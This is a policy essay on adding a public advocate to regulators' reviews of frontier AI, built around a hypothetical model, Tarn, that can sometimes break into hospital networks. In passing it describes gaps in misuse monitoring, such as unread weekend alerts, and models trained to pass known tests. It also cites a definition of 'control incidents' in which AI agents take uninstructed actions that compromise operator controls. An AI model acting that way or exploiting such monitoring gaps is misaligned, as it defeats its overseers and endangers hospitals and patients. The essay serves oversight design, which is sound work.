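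These answers let people see whether the advocate pursued their concerns, but not whether the answers were right. A second cleared reviewer, chosen by the legislature, could examine a few completed cases each year and report whether the public answers matched the secret evidence. The advocate would know that someone might check any case. Trusting two people is better than trusting one, but the public still wouldn't see the evidence itself.

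### Questions and independent tests

The advocate can question Fellside directly or through the regulator. Direct questions are faster and make it easier to follow up an evasive answer, but Fellside could fairly complain if it had to answer hundreds of them as well as the regulator's. A limit of 30 questions, each with a three-day deadline, would protect both sides. Without a deadline, Fellside could wait until day 29 to answer. The 30-day clock should therefore stop while an answer is overdue.

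One question concerns the assumption that hospitals repair flaws within ten days, a figure Fellside took from large technology companies. The advocate cannot tell hospitals what Tarn can do, but can ask how long they usually take to repair a serious flaw. They answer 90 days. If the danger is proportional to the time a flaw stays open, the chance of a deadly attack is nine times Fellside's estimate. That is 9 in 20,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,200, which is 4.5 times the legal limit.

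The independent tests can either repeat Fellside's or be new ones. Buhl and colleagues recommend that reviewers reproduce selected tests, which takes relatively few resources and can expose mistakes. New tests can find dangers that Fellside never looked for. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants his proposed standards body eventually to write tests that developers have not seen and so cannot train their models to pass. But two weeks is very little time to develop a good new test. Evaluators already embedded in Fellside could start sooner, but Fellside would have chosen them.

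The testers first repeat the hospital break-in 100 times instead of ten, and Tarn succeeds three times. A model with a 3 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 74 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰), so Fellside's result was not strong evidence. In 100 independent attempts, such a model would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time.

Fellside replies that its misuse monitor would catch a real attacker after a few failed attempts. That may be true, but Fellside's safety case was that Tarn lacked the ability. Because Fellside is now relying on a safeguard instead, it has to show that the monitor works.

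Testers can also waste effort on the wrong version. Axios reported that officials had encouraged American companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Results from a near-final model are more likely to apply to the product, but by then the developer may have scheduled its launch and be reluctant to change anything. Fellside should have to identify the exact version it submits and report any later change.

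### Objections, reasons and appeal

By day 19 the regulator intends to approve Tarn without restrictions. It records this provisional decision and lodges a sealed copy with a court. The next day the advocate submits four objections:

- Hospitals take about 90 days to repair flaws, so the risk exceeds the legal limit.
- Tarn can sometimes break into a hospital network, contrary to the safety case.
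- Nobody seems to read misuse alerts at weekends, because the staff rota covers only weekdays.
- The legal limit counts only deaths, so it ignores an attack that cancels thousands of operations without killing anyone.

The law could let the advocate object to anything, or require each objection to identify a disputed claim, the evidence against it and a proposed change. The stricter rule would make objections easier to answer, but could exclude a serious problem that nobody yet knows how to fix. If the number of objections is unlimited, an anxious advocate might submit 50 and the regulator might concentrate on the weakest. A workable compromise would let the advocate raise any number of objections but choose five that the regulator must answer in full.

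Full reasons take longer to write than a brief decision and are easier to attack in court, and officials may word them defensively. But developers benefit from reasons too. In June 2026 the government pressed OpenAI to limit a new model to partners the government had approved. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden technology adviser, describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what the government would approve. The Brennan Center (2026) called an earlier ban on foreigners using an Anthropic model "chaotic".

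On day 26 the regulator accepts the first two objections. It approves Tarn on the condition that only vetted security teams can use its hacking abilities for the first 90 days, so that hospitals can repair the flaws it finds. Before Fellside offers those abilities more widely, it must submit a new argument that its safeguards work. The third objection was mistaken because a contractor reads the alerts at weekends. The regulator rejects the fourth because it has no power to change the limit, and the legislature chose to count only deaths.

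If the regulator publishes these reasons only after the release, an appeal may come too late, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep it whatever a court decides. But if every appeal automatically stopped a release, an advocate or a competitor with a right of appeal could use a weak case to delay a safe product. A judge could instead decide within two days whether to pause the release, based on whether the appeal raises a serious question and whether waiting would prevent irreversible harm. Without such a deadline, an appeal could take longer than the whole review.

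Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that gives courts a narrower role. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, independent evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding them. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and involve more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other federal body could suspend a model, so a federal public advocate would have to persuade the department to act.

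Tarn's advocate publishes a dissent asking the legislature to change the limit, rather than appealing. The regulator was right about its powers, so a court would be unlikely to help with the fourth objection.

### How many more unsafe systems would an advocate catch?

One successful review cannot show whether an advocate is worth having. Suppose the regulator reviewed 1,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe, meaning they exceeded the legal limit. If it caught half of those, the other 50 would pass, or 5 per cent of all submissions.

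An advocate who ran independent tests might catch 30 per cent of those 50. One who read only the regulator's file would tend to miss the same things as the regulator, and might catch 3 per cent. Suppose each also mistakenly objected to 10 per cent of the 900 safe systems.

| For every 1,000 submissions | No advocate | Advocate who tests independently | Advocate who reads the same file |
|---|---|---|---|
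| Unsafe systems that pass | 50 (5%) | 35 (3.5%) | 48.5 (4.85%) |
| Safe systems that face a mistaken objection | 0 | 90 (9%) | 90 (9%) |
| Mistaken objections for each extra unsafe system caught | – | 6 | 60 |

The 30 per cent is a share of the systems the regulator missed. An advocate who could catch 30 per cent of all unsafe systems might catch a much smaller share of these, since the regulator would already have caught the easiest ones. To be independent, the advocate would need good engineers and either different tests or information from people the regulator had not asked, such as the hospitals in Tarn's review.

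Even the better advocate could cause expensive delays. If each mistaken objection held up a safe system for 14 days, and each day cost Fellside and its users $10 million in lost benefits, six mistaken objections would cost $840 million. Leaving aside the advocate's own budget, the independent tests would be worthwhile only if keeping one unsafe system off the market prevented more than $840 million of expected harm. For the advocate who read the same file, the threshold would be $8.4 billion.

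Unsafe systems may also be rarer than one in ten. If only 2 per cent of submissions were unsafe, the advocate with independent tests would catch three more unsafe systems in every 1,000 submissions and mistakenly object to 98 safe ones. With the same delays, each additional unsafe system caught would involve about 33 mistaken objections and cost about $4.6 billion.

Regulators can reduce these costs by resolving objections quickly. If they needed only three extra days to dismiss a mistaken objection, the $840 million would fall to $180 million. The objection about weekend alerts caused no delay, because the regulator dealt with it before day 26. Delay can also reduce safety, because criminals might use another model to find flaws in hospitals' systems before the hospitals can use Tarn to find and repair them.

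### Comment, reasons, delay or veto

The calculation also assumes that the regulator acts on every correct objection. If the advocate could only comment and the regulator acted on 40 per cent of its correct objections, six of the 15 extra catches would count and 44 unsafe systems would pass instead of 35. If a duty to give reasons raised the rate to 80 per cent, 38 would pass. These rates are invented, but they show how good tests can have less effect when the advocate has little power.

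The staff numbers below are rough minimums for one review.

| Power | What the regulator must do | Staff | Technical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Receive the advocate's views | 2: a lead and an engineer | Someone who can interpret test results |
| Demand reasons | Answer the main objections | 4: also a lawyer and a statistician | Access to test logs |
| Delay | Wait while someone checks a serious objection | 8: also four testers | The model, computing power and a secure laboratory |
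| Veto | Refuse approval if the advocate objects | 20 or more | The ability to review the whole safety case |

A right to comment is easy to grant and cannot obstruct anyone, but the regulator can ignore the comments. A right to reasons makes them harder to ignore and still leaves the decision to officials. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends that similar bodies for AI companies have both binding and advisory powers, and that companies respond publicly to both kinds of ruling. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its content decisions on its social networks.

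A power to delay a release is most useful when the release is irreversible and a few more days of testing could settle a factual dispute. To prevent abuse, the law could allow one delay of up to seven days per review and require the advocate to name the test that would settle the dispute. The advocate would need testers to use this power well, because without them the delay would produce no new information.

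Giving the public advocate a veto guarantees that nobody can ignore them, but it makes them a second regulator. The developer would then have as much reason to win over the advocate as it has to win over the regulator, and nobody would be left to criticise the decision from outside. Mistaken objections would also block safe systems instead of delaying them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start, while Demis Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. Both plans would leave the power to stop a model with the body that reviews it, and a public advocate would not need a veto under either.

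The advocate's budget has to match these powers. In November 2026 América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reported that the American government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Suppose an advocate received a tenth of the regulator's budget, the ratio in Florida's utility cases. If the regulator were as small as the American centre, the advocate would have $1 million, which at $300,000 a person would pay for three people and no computing. If the regulator had Britain's budget, the advocate would have about $8 million, enough for the eight-person team and substantial testing.

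Advocates also need some technical capacity independent of the government. The American centre has lost staff and dismissed a new director within days of hiring him, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems operate. An advocate who relied on those reports would have lost an important source of evidence, even though the advocate's own powers had not changed.

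### Influence or a token seat

The sociologist Philip Selznick used "co-optation" to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to ward off threats to it. He used the term in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in the American South. In formal co-optation, the outsiders have a visible role and share responsibility for decisions, but may have little say in them. In informal co-optation, powerful groups gain real influence that the organisation does not openly acknowledge.

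The Authority prided itself on working with local people. It ran much of its farm programme through agricultural colleges with close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers. The programme's officials then sided with the Federation against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers. An AI regulator could similarly give the advocate a prominent seat while the developer's engineers quietly decided which tests counted. It could then tell critics that the public had taken part.

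*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), by the American urban policy expert Sherry Arnstein, ranks public participation by how much power people have, on eight rungs from manipulation to full citizen control. She counted informing people, consulting them and placating them with a few seats as tokenism, because officials could still do as they liked. A right only to comment on Tarn would be consultation. A power to delay would be closer to what she called partnership, because the regulator would have a reason to negotiate, and a veto would rank higher still.

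Arnstein's ladder helps identify roles that have no power, but a higher rung is not always better for the public. An advocate who had a veto but caught only 3 per cent of the systems the regulator had missed would rank above one who caught 30 per cent but could only demand reasons. Arnstein was also writing about residents' involvement in programmes in their own neighbourhoods, whereas a public advocate is a professional who may lose touch with the people at risk.

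The record of a review gives better evidence of influence than the title of the post.

| Measure | Tarn's review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | One condition that was not in the sealed draft | A regulator may omit a condition so that it can concede it later |
| Answered objections | Four answered, two of them accepted | A full reply may avoid the evidence |
| Documents refused | Three of 12 | An advocate who stops asking meets no refusals |
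| Dissents | One | Silence may mean agreement or fear of losing the post |
| Later incidents | None yet | Serious accidents are rare and may go undetected |

The sealed draft is especially informative because it records what the regulator would have done without the objections. It does not show any influence the advocate had earlier. For example, Fellside may have fixed several problems before day 1 because it expected an advocate to look for them.

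The number of objections alone is a poor measure of an advocate's work. In the example with 1,000 submissions, the advocate who ran independent tests would make 105 objections to systems the regulator was ready to approve, 90 mistaken and 15 correct. The advocate who read the same file would make about 92, of which only one or two would be correct. The first advocate would therefore catch about ten times as many unsafe systems with a similar number of objections. Paying advocates per objection would encourage them to object more often, whether or not they were right.

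Acceptance rates also need careful interpretation. Yoshino and Lemos report that, by the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the Board's more than 300 recommendations "either whole or in part". A company could adopt the easy part of a recommendation, reject the important part and still have it counted as adopted. An outside reviewer should record what each accepted objection changed and whether the developer carried out the change.

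Later incidents would be the most direct test, but a regulator that reviewed 20 systems a year would learn from them slowly. On the same assumptions, an advocate with independent tests would catch one extra unsafe system about every three years, and an unsafe system might cause no disaster for decades. Counting near misses would provide more evidence. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three American agencies defined a "control incident" in October 2026 as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. They defined a near miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

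That definition would not cover the danger the advocate raised about Tarn. If a criminal told Tarn to attack a hospital, Tarn would be following instructions, so a register of control incidents alone would omit the attack. The regulator would also need to count misuse, and compare what happened with the predictions in the safety case and in the objections.

A quicker test would be to plant errors. Each year, independent examiners could put 20 known flaws into practice safety cases, choosing ones that the regulator's staff had already missed. An advocate who catches 30 per cent of such flaws would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least three of the 20, compared with about 2 per cent for one who catches 3 per cent. The advocate might take more care in an exercise than in a real review, so the examiners should disguise some practice cases as real submissions.
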